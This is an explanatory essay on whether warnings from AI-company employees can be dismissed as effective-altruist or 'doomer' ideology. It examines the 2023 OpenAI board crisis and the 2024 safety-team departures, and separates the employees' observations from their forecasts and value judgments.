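# Dismissing AI employees' warnings as effective-altruist or "doomer" ideology

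## What the charge says and where it came from

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, have repeatedly warned the public about the technology they work on. Some have resigned to do so. Their opponents often reply that the warnings come from a shared worldview, usually effective altruism or "doomerism", and that listeners can therefore discount them. This reply, the ideology charge, has been a regular part of American arguments about AI since 2023.

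### The movement and its worry about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early members of the movement focused mostly on global poverty, malaria and the welfare of farm animals. They ranked causes by how much was at stake, how much of the problem more effort could solve, and how few people were already working on it. In a 2024 survey of the movement that Forlini cites, the average age was 32, about 69 percent of respondents were men and 70 percent leaned left, which makes the movement an easy target for a Republican administration.

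Two further ideas, longtermism and existential risk, brought AI into the ranking. Longtermists, an influential group within EA, hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce what it can become. Effective altruists compare causes by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so a small change in the odds of extinction outweighs almost anything else. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation, without counting people not yet born. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the probability used, and for AI nobody can calculate that probability from past cases.

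The rationalist community took up AI earlier. It is a loose movement around a group of blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members are especially interested in probability theory and common errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky had already co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to work on advanced AI, and its leaders have since concluded that further AI development will lead to human extinction by default. Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers overlap heavily. "The community" is a convenient name for these groups and their funders, training programmes and forums.

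People from the community had ties to the AI companies from early on. The investor Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked grant-maker, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He also cites Time magazine, which found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead the company, have not identified as effective altruists. Salon (2024) argued that no group had done more to accelerate the race towards human-level AI than the people now warning about it.

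Many of these employees were worried about AI before they took the job. Forlini writes that adherents went to work at the leading labs because they already believed that AI could both advance humanity and do it great harm. When such a person says that AI is dangerous, they may not be basing it on anything they learned inside the company, and their job title doesn't prove that they have new evidence. This supports the charge. But the same history makes talk of infiltration rather odd, since people with these views helped found and fund the companies. The worry also spread beyond the community. In May 2023, more than a hundred professors of AI, along with leaders of all three companies, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

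People who worry about AI often express the worry as "P(doom)", their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term started as rationalist shorthand, apparently in a 2009 LessWrong comment, and spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yudkowsky puts his above 95 percent, Dario Amodei has given 10 to 25 percent, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has said less than 0.01 percent. The figures are hard to compare because speakers often don't specify which outcomes count as doom, over what period, or whether they are assuming that someone builds human-level AI.

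Effective altruism's reputation suffered badly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous supporter, and his foundation had given money to EA organisations. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison (Yáñez-Richards, EFE, September 2026). A year after the collapse, Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, described effective altruism in passing as a theory "made infamous by disgraced crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried".

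FTX is somewhat relevant to how far to trust a close-knit group's judgment, though not to whether AI is dangerous. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) drew the parallel about judgment, noting that Bankman-Fried had surrounded himself with fellow effective altruists and repeatedly ignored established norms for evaluating risky investments.

### The word "doomer"

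The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. By 2008, members of internet forums about oil running out were using it for people who expected society to collapse. It became a meme in 2018 through a cartoon of a despondent young man, and writers on climate change picked it up soon afterwards.

Opponents of the people accused did much to spread the charge in the AI debate. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes how a writer under the name Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism, and e/acc's followers want technology to advance as fast as possible. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a quantum computing engineer, The Independent reported. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reached a much larger audience in June 2023 with a 7,000-word essay in defence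 of AI. The headline of Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) described the essay as an attack on "doomers".

Few of the people called doomers seem to use the word for themselves, and there is little agreement about what it means. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its writer asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions. The writer had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above 80 percent or so, a definition that Amodei is nowhere near meeting. The usual, looser sense covers anyone who thinks that advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. In talk about climate, the word can also mean a fatalist who sees no point in trying, an attitude that is rare among people who worry about AI. The post's main objection is that the label turns a belief based on particular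 arguments and evidence into a fixed trait of a person, after which people argue about tribes. Dismissing a warning as ideology also depends on treating a belief as a trait.

The label became prominent in stages. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, founders and investors online blamed "doomers" and effective altruists. By mid-2024, as safety researchers were leaving OpenAI, Salon was also using "AI doomers", but for people it held responsible for the AI race. In 2025 David Sacks, an investor who had demanded a new OpenAI board in 2023, used the word while serving as Donald Trump's adviser on AI. In September 2026, after prominent figures in the industry had called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

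### Four claims in one

People who make the ideology charge usually run four claims together:

1. The warners share a worldview.
2. So their agreement counts as one voice, not many.
3. So their beliefs come from assumptions and not from evidence.
4. So they pursue a hidden aim, such as control of the technology.

Critics have made every part of this charge. Semafor's argument was about worldview and how little independent checking goes on. It described an "insular universe" of non-profits, forecasting centres, conferences and web forums, much of it funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and complained that its members seldom consulted outside experts, for instance on how governments have handled biological threats. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, addressed the source of the beliefs when he told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted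 ideology", as Scribner reports. Beff Jezos alleged a hidden aim most plainly, in a post during the OpenAI crisis that Lichtenberg quotes: "This was always their plan. Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt."

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made a related accusation in September 2026. Yáñez-Richards reports that Sankar compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, because in both cases an enlightened few claim special knowledge of where humanity is heading and conclude that they must restrict everyone else for their own good. Many of the people he has in mind do want restrictions, but they ask for them in public, so the demand alone isn't evidence that they are hiding something.

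People who share a worldview can still have independent evidence. Suppose that five engineers at an AI company all came through the same EA-funded fellowship and share its worldview, and that all five state publicly that the company released a system before finishing a safety test. If they worked on five different teams and each saw a separate record of the unfinished test, their agreement is much stronger evidence than one engineer's statement, because even if one of them misread a record, there would still be four others.

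If instead only one engineer had seen a record and told the other four about it, the five signatures would be roughly as much evidence as one. But the engineers' belief would still be based on a document that an investigator could ask to see, not on anything the fellowship taught.

In another version of the case, nobody saw a record. The five engineers infer that the company must have cut the test short because the fellowship taught them that companies in a race do so. Here the belief does come from an assumption. But the engineers may still be sincere, explain openly how they reached their conclusion, and want only for the company to finish the test. They may even be right, since the company could have cut the test short even if nobody had good grounds for saying so. Conversely, an engineer who secretly hoped to take over the company could still have a genuine record.

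A critic needs separate evidence for each claim. A shared worldview is the easiest to document, because grants, jobs and board seats are often on public record. Those records don't prove the other claims, though it can be tempting to use them that way. A hidden aim is the hardest to prove, because the critic has to show both what people want and that they are concealing it.

### Ideology and marketing

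This charge is easily confused with the accusation that warnings about AI are marketing or a bid for favourable regulation. On this view, a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and rules that only rich companies can afford to follow will keep competitors out.

Andreessen made the two accusations against different people in his June 2023 essay, which his firm, a16z, published. He divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the American ban on alcohol, which religious campaigners wanted on moral grounds and smugglers profited from. As SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him, "The Baptists are naive ideologues, the Bootleggers are cynical operators", and the operators tend to win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed to reform American banking after the financial crisis. He said the big banks took over the reformers' cause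 and ended up much larger than before. Although Andreessen did much to spread the label, he also wrote that identifying the actors and impugning their motives "isn't sufficient" and that the arguments of both groups deserve a hearing on their merits.

The ideology charge is that the speaker believes the warning too readily, while the marketing charge is that the warning is good for business, whatever the speaker believes. Different evidence bears on each. If an employee resigns and gives up valuable shares, it becomes hard to maintain that they were promoting the company, but the ideology charge is unaffected, because a true believer would do the same. A grant from an EA funder supports the claim of a shared worldview but has almost no bearing on the marketing charge. The suspicion of marketing fits companies and their chief executives best. Semafor raised a version of it against OpenAI,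 writing that lip service to safety had given the company public relations cover. A critic who alleges marketing, learns about the forfeited shares and switches to ideology has made a new accusation, which needs its own evidence.

### The order of the questions

Someone with a warning and this reply in hand can work through the matter in the following order:

1. Ask whether the worldview explains what people actually did, starting with the OpenAI board in 2023.
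2. Sort what an employee saw from what the employee predicts or finds unacceptable. The OpenAI departures of 2024 offer examples of each.
3. Establish which documented ties the warners have to one another and to the community.
4. Work out how much their agreement is worth, given those ties.
5. Check whether shared assumptions account for the high estimates of risk.
6. Look for an answer to the warning inside the reply, and set the label aside. The public campaign of 2025 and 2026 gives plenty of material.
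7. Look for support from people outside the community, including in the case of the 2026 resignations.
8. Decide which of the four claims the evidence supports, and discount the warning only as far as those claims justify.

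## Whether ideology explains what people did: the OpenAI board crisis of 2023

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, they explained very little. Since then, a law firm's review, a sworn deposition and a three-week trial have revealed much about their reasons, so readers can now check the claim that ideology drove the decision against what the people involved wrote and did.

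### Five days in November

A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its board could dismiss the chief executive. The non-profit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University think tank.

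On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document ending Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors appointed chief technology officer Mira Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest.

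Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes the weekend that followed. Negotiations over Altman's return continued until Sunday, when the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman and Brockman came back. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, was ready to hire them all. Murati signed the letter first, and Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier, apologised and signed it too. On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

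### What people said at the time

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture investor in OpenAI, gave the ideology explanation its best-known wording. He wrote in an opinion piece for The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and its misapplication, could have delayed enormous benefits such as free doctors for everyone. *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (Robison, 2023) quotes him as saying on stage that December that the directors had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". Khosla had money at stake, since the crisis had made the value of OpenAI investors' shares uncertain.

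The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* set out the theory at more length. It argued that the events made sense only once one noticed that all the plotters believed superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. On this account, the directors expelled Altman as a heretic for developing AI too fast.

Others were less sure. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made his attack on the board conditional on the crisis being "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology). Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted him and added that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed to the crisis.

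### Counting the seats

The factual basis for the ideological explanation was the board's membership. Semafor reported that three of the six members, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had "deep ties" to effective altruism.

Toner had clear ties to effective altruism (EA). She had worked at Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz funds, and at several other EA-linked organisations. Open Philanthropy also funded the think tank where she was director of strategy. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the main EA institutions, and William MacAskill had named her that year as one of the movement's "senior figures". Both women were also on the board of the EA-linked Centre for the Governance of AI.

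D'Angelo's tie to EA was much weaker. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook in the early 2000s, he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, and he had repeatedly voiced worries about AI like those common in the movement. The first two are business connections to a man who also funds EA, and many people outside EA share those worries. Semafor mentioned no EA job, grant or post for D'Angelo. Roberts counted "at least two" directors with ties, McCauley and Toner, and Platformer named the same pair. The Daily Beast claimed links for every remaining director but never mentioned D'Angelo. He kept his seat on the board that took Altman back, which suggests that Altman's side didn't regard him as a zealot either.

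Semafor described Sutskever more loosely, as generally sympathetic to EA in his views on AI. He took the danger of AI seriously. Roberts repeats a report in The Atlantic that Sutskever had commissioned and burned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that does not pursue the aims people intend. But he was hardly Toner's ally. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever later testified that he had thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

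It is therefore more accurate to count two directors with deep ties to effective altruism than three. Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes, and only four directors signed, so the dismissal needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

Semafor reports that in September 2023, before the crisis, OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists" and that their contact with the movement was largely about AI safety. The Daily Beast called this claim debunked. It is very hard to defend in McCauley's case, though someone can work for EA-funded organisations without considering herself a member of the movement. The board's ties to the movement did not change between September, when the company had a reason to play them down, and November, when its investors had a reason to play them up.

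### The later evidence

The earliest evidence of motive is the board's own statement about candour, but the directors wanted to justify themselves and the wording was vague enough to cover almost anything. The day after the dismissal, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that it resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or anything in the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". On Sunday Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Lightcap was trying to calm a frightened workforce, and Shear depended on the directors for what he knew. Still, Shear had little reason to hide a safety motive, since he thought AI might be catastrophic and had said publicly that he would cut the pace of development from "a 10 to a two".

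In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers concluded that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. They found that the decision to remove Altman came from a loss of trust in him, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. The review found that the board had been within its rights, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

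OpenAI had already taken Altman back when it commissioned this review. OpenAI (2023) explained that two of its new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review and chose the firm. OODA Loop (2024) noted that the company did not publish the full report. It obviously suited OpenAI to hear that nobody had been worried about the safety of its products. But the summary contains no finding that ideologues had ousted Altman, although such a finding would also have suited him.

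The review has critics. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis is not neutral, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies, has four children with him, and was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Toner gave part of her own side in a podcast in 2024. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published a detailed reconstruction by the reporter Keach Hagey, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, went through its main points:

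- Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He said that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when Toner found that it had approved only one.
- He did not tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and for tax reasons.
- He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of her article. McCauley had said no such thing.

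Thezvi also relays an explanation that the directors stayed silent to protect Murati, who had given them much of their information. He calls the EA story a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies. He worries about AI himself, so he has a reason to clear the community's name, but the four complaints come from Hagey's reporting.

Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025, in a lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had filed in 2024. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He talked to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then sent all three a 52-page memo. He wrote on the first page that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and sets his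 executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had checked her stories with the people named in them, and he repeatedly said no. For instance, he had written that the start-up investor Y Combinator had once pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not know whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had gone through safety review. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But some of the memo was based on his own experience, such as an episode in which Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

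Sutskever had interests on both sides. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value, and he believed that the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had reasons to go easy on Altman. He also had reasons to criticize him, because he had his own vote to defend and had by then founded another AI company.

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. His lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Toner testified that there had been no single cause, only a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including complaints from senior managers and lies (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

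Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. She had listed many of her complaints about him, such as constant panic and shifting priorities, in a document dated September 2022. Field reports that she called her concerns "completely management related". Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

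Altman denied that he was dishonest. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his board. Even if he did not, the directors may have dismissed him because they believed he was lying to them.

### Comparing the explanations

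If ideology drove Altman's dismissal, we would expect the directors' private reasons to have been mostly about the danger or speed of AI, and the complaints to have started with Toner and McCauley. People outside the movement would have been hard to win over. The directors would also have looked for a successor who would slow the company down, and they would have been fairly unconcerned about losing the company altogether.

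If the directors instead fired Altman because they had stopped believing what he told them, their reasons would probably be particular episodes reported by people who worked with him, whatever those people thought about AI. The directors would probably also have expected OpenAI to carry on much as before under someone they trusted.

| Item in the record | Fits ideology? | Fits a dispute about honesty? |
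|---|---|---|
| Murati's and Sutskever's written complaints are mostly about management and lying | No | Yes |
| The complaints came largely from two senior executives, one of whom wanted Altman to stay | No | Yes |
| D'Angelo voted for the dismissal and probably asked for the screenshots | Not especially | Yes |
| The directors first chose Murati, who ran products as well as research and safety | No | Yes |
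| They did not expect to destabilise the company, according to WilmerHale | No | Yes |
| Altman reportedly misdescribed safety approvals | Yes | Yes |
| The directors acted in haste and did not hear Altman's side | Partly | Partly |
| They then chose Shear, who wanted AI development to slow down | Yes | Partly |
| They discussed a merger with Anthropic | Yes | Partly |
| Toner said that destroying the company could fit its mission | Yes | Partly |

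The record fits a dispute about honesty better overall, but the last few rows deserve a closer look.

Toner made her remark after the dismissal, at a meeting between the directors and the executives. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied, even more directly, that it would be consistent. In their letter, staff held the remark against the board. Few company directors would say this, and it suggests that Toner ranked the company's survival well below her idea of the mission. In principle she had a case, because OpenAI's founders had set up the board to put the mission ahead of money, and a mission about all of humanity does not require any one company to survive. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but for him the answer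 that weekend was "definitely" no. Because she was answering a threat after the vote, the remark is better evidence of how she behaved in the crisis than of why she started it.

The proposed merger with Anthropic is harder to explain without ideology. On the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but none of the other directors opposed it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles. Directors who only wanted a truthful chief executive did not need to hand the company to a rival with deep EA ties among its early staff and funders. But they may have considered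 Anthropic because former leaders of OpenAI had founded it, and few other people could have taken over such a company at a weekend's notice.

During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer also pointed out that Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which was associated with Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is at Anthropic. These connections add very little, because the call with Anthropic is evidence whether or not any of these people had met before.

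Critics could also cite a text that, Field reports, Murati sent Altman during the negotiations. She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". The directors may have feared AGI itself, or what would happen if a man they considered a liar controlled it.

The two explanations overlap, because a director who thinks the company may build something catastrophic will mind being misled more than one who thinks it makes useful software. Sutskever also said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, and Fortune (2024) reports that he had raised alarms about Altman's inattention to the risks of AI. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

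The directors' worldview may well help explain why they reacted so drastically, but it explains much less about where the complaints came from. Murati supplied a large part of the evidence and found Altman deceptive at times, but she did not conclude that he had to be removed.

Her central role also weakens the case against Altman, because Sutskever's memo and her own testimony are largely the same evidence. But some complaints did not come through her. Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and Zilis testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern that it was released without anyone telling them.

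### From directors to employees

Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, and more than 750 of them signed the letter. This counts against the claim that effective altruists had captured the company. According to Hagey's account, as thezvi relates it, Peter Thiel had warned Altman that half the company believed the movement's ideas about AI. If Thiel was right, very few of those believers supported the directors.

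The signatures are poor evidence about the complaints. The letter objected to how the board had handled the dismissal, and the directors had told the staff almost nothing. Sutskever had shown his 52-page memo to nobody else at the company except possibly Murati, so the other employees who signed could not have weighed its contents. McCauley testified that the directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

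Critics have since applied the label they gave these directors to employees who warn about AI. The dismissal was a decision by four directors using a legal power, and their announcement contained no warning about the technology. Motive matters a great deal in judging such a decision, because directors are supposed to use their powers for the organisation's purposes and not their own. It matters much less when an employee reports something that records can confirm, such as a skipped safety test. Even if ideology had driven all four directors, that would not be evidence that an engineer who resigned a year later had misdescribed what happened on her team.

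The typical mistake in a case like this is to infer a motive from an affiliation when a documented reason is available. The Daily Beast's article, for example, quoted Lightcap's assurance that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance, concluded that the board's talk of candour must be a pretext, and inferred the real motive from the directors' EA ties. But Lightcap had also ruled out safety as the reason in the same sentence as that assurance.

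People had some excuse for attributing the directors' actions to ideology in November 2023, when the directors would not explain themselves and their affiliations were easy to look up, but they have less excuse now. A critic who thinks the stated reason was a pretext needs evidence from before the vote, such as messages in which the directors planned to slow down OpenAI's research. WilmerHale's lawyers had more than 30,000 documents to review, and they concluded that the pace of development was not the reason.

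## Sorting what employees saw from what they predict: the OpenAI departures of 2024

In 2024 OpenAI lost much of the staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AI, and several of them criticised the company in public. They often mixed reports of what had happened inside OpenAI with predictions about what AI would do and judgments of the company's conduct. A shared worldview affects these kinds of statement differently, so it makes sense to separate them before discounting any.

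### Observations, forecasts and values

An observation claim is a statement about something the employee saw or read inside the company, such as a contract, a budget or a skipped review. Employees' worldviews can influence which events they notice and report, and how alarming they make those events sound. But records, such as the contract itself, could confirm or refute the claim whatever the employee believes.

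A forecast claim is a statement about what AI will do or how likely a catastrophe is. Forecasters have few past cases to calculate from, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. The charge of ideology is strongest against this kind of claim, although people who forecast that all will be well also rely on assumptions.

A value claim is a judgment about what is acceptable, responsible or worth risking. Someone who thinks a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is too high hasn't made a factual mistake, and neither has someone who would accept it for the sake of new medicines. Both are expressing a worldview, so calling a value claim ideological is often accurate, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer the opposite value.

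Many sentences contain more than one kind of claim. When the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that the company was "recklessly racing" to be first, the racing was something he could have observed, and "recklessly" was a judgment. A practical test is whether a document could show the speaker to be wrong. If one could, the sentence contains an observation claim, and the next step is to find out whether the employee saw the event or only heard about it.

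### Who left and what they said

William Saunders, a research engineer, left OpenAI in February 2024. The podcast Your Undivided Attention, which interviewed him, attributed his departure to "systemic issues" at the company.

Kokotajlo resigned in April. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, and the company had asked him to forecast AI progress. He told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" by devoting more of OpenAI's effort to the dangers of AI. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

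Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI reportedly dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* points out that the details of the dismissal come from Aschenbrenner's own account.

The two leaders of that team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other in May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". Leike, however, wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned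 its remaining members.

On 4 June a group of current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It has thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, though press counts differ, partly because the New York Times referred to nine people from OpenAI. Seven signatories gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

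The signatories mostly made value claims. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- The companies should not forbid criticism about risks or punish it financially.
- They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
- They should let staff criticise them openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

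The letter also contains a hedged forecast. The signatories wrote that losing control of AI could end in human extinction, but they gave no probability. Of the things they reported observing, the easiest to check is their claim that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

More people left during the rest of the year. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained in August. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's AGI readiness team, left at the end of the year after learning that OpenAI would dissolve the team. She testified about this in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

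### How the press and OpenAI responded

The press brought up ideology early. In the week Sutskever left, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* presented his exit as a defeat for people who doubted Altman's fast releases, and called the doomers' scenarios "increasingly far-fetched". The New York Times wrote in June that "some of the former employees have ties to effective altruism", and explained that critics accuse the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. It did not specify which employees or what ties, so readers could not tell whether the sentence applied to Kokotajlo, whose forecasts and allegations the article described next.

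Goldman contrasted Kokotajlo's account with the views of AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who think the threat to humanity is overhyped and AGI is decades away. They also object that organisations with ties to effective altruism fund much of the work on AGI risk. This is a serious disagreement about a forecast, but it doesn't change how many safety researchers had left OpenAI.

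OpenAI itself did not attribute the warnings to ideology in its public replies. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also mentioned an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. A spokesperson gave Goldman much the same statement in August. It was courteous but did not address any of the specific allegations.

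### How the claims came out

| Claim | Type | How to check it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who left could lose vested equity for criticising OpenAI | Observation | Read the exit papers | True, by the company's admission |
| OpenAI did not give the superalignment team the computing power it had promised | Observation | Compare allocation records with the promise | OpenAI published the promise; only unnamed sources describe the shortfall |
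| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it | Observation, second-hand | Check which model ran, and the board's decisions | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then admitted it; journalists' interviews and internal documents support the lack of approval |
| Safety took "a backseat to shiny products" | Observation and value | Budgets, staffing and test schedules can show a shift, but not whether it was wrong | Sworn testimony and unnamed sources support a shift |
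| Nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left by August 2024 | Observation, probably partly second-hand | Personnel records | Plausible, since the press named many who left, but OpenAI did not confirm the total |
| AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027 | Forecast | Agree on a definition and wait | No agreed result |
| AI has a 70 percent chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity | Forecast | No company record can settle it | Unresolved |
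| AI companies should let staff warn the public about risks | Value | Argue about it | No record can settle it |

The claim about exit contracts has the best support. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. They would also forfeit the equity if they refused to sign. Hilton said he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024).

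After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May, Altman conceded that the provision "should never have been something we had in any documents or communication". The company said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it. It had little to gain from a false admission, so even readers who distrust every former employee can accept that the terms existed.

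Altman added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. These are also observation claims, and they rest on his word and the company's. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. His willingness to lose it is evidence that he was sincere, but the clause's existence does not depend on his sincerity.

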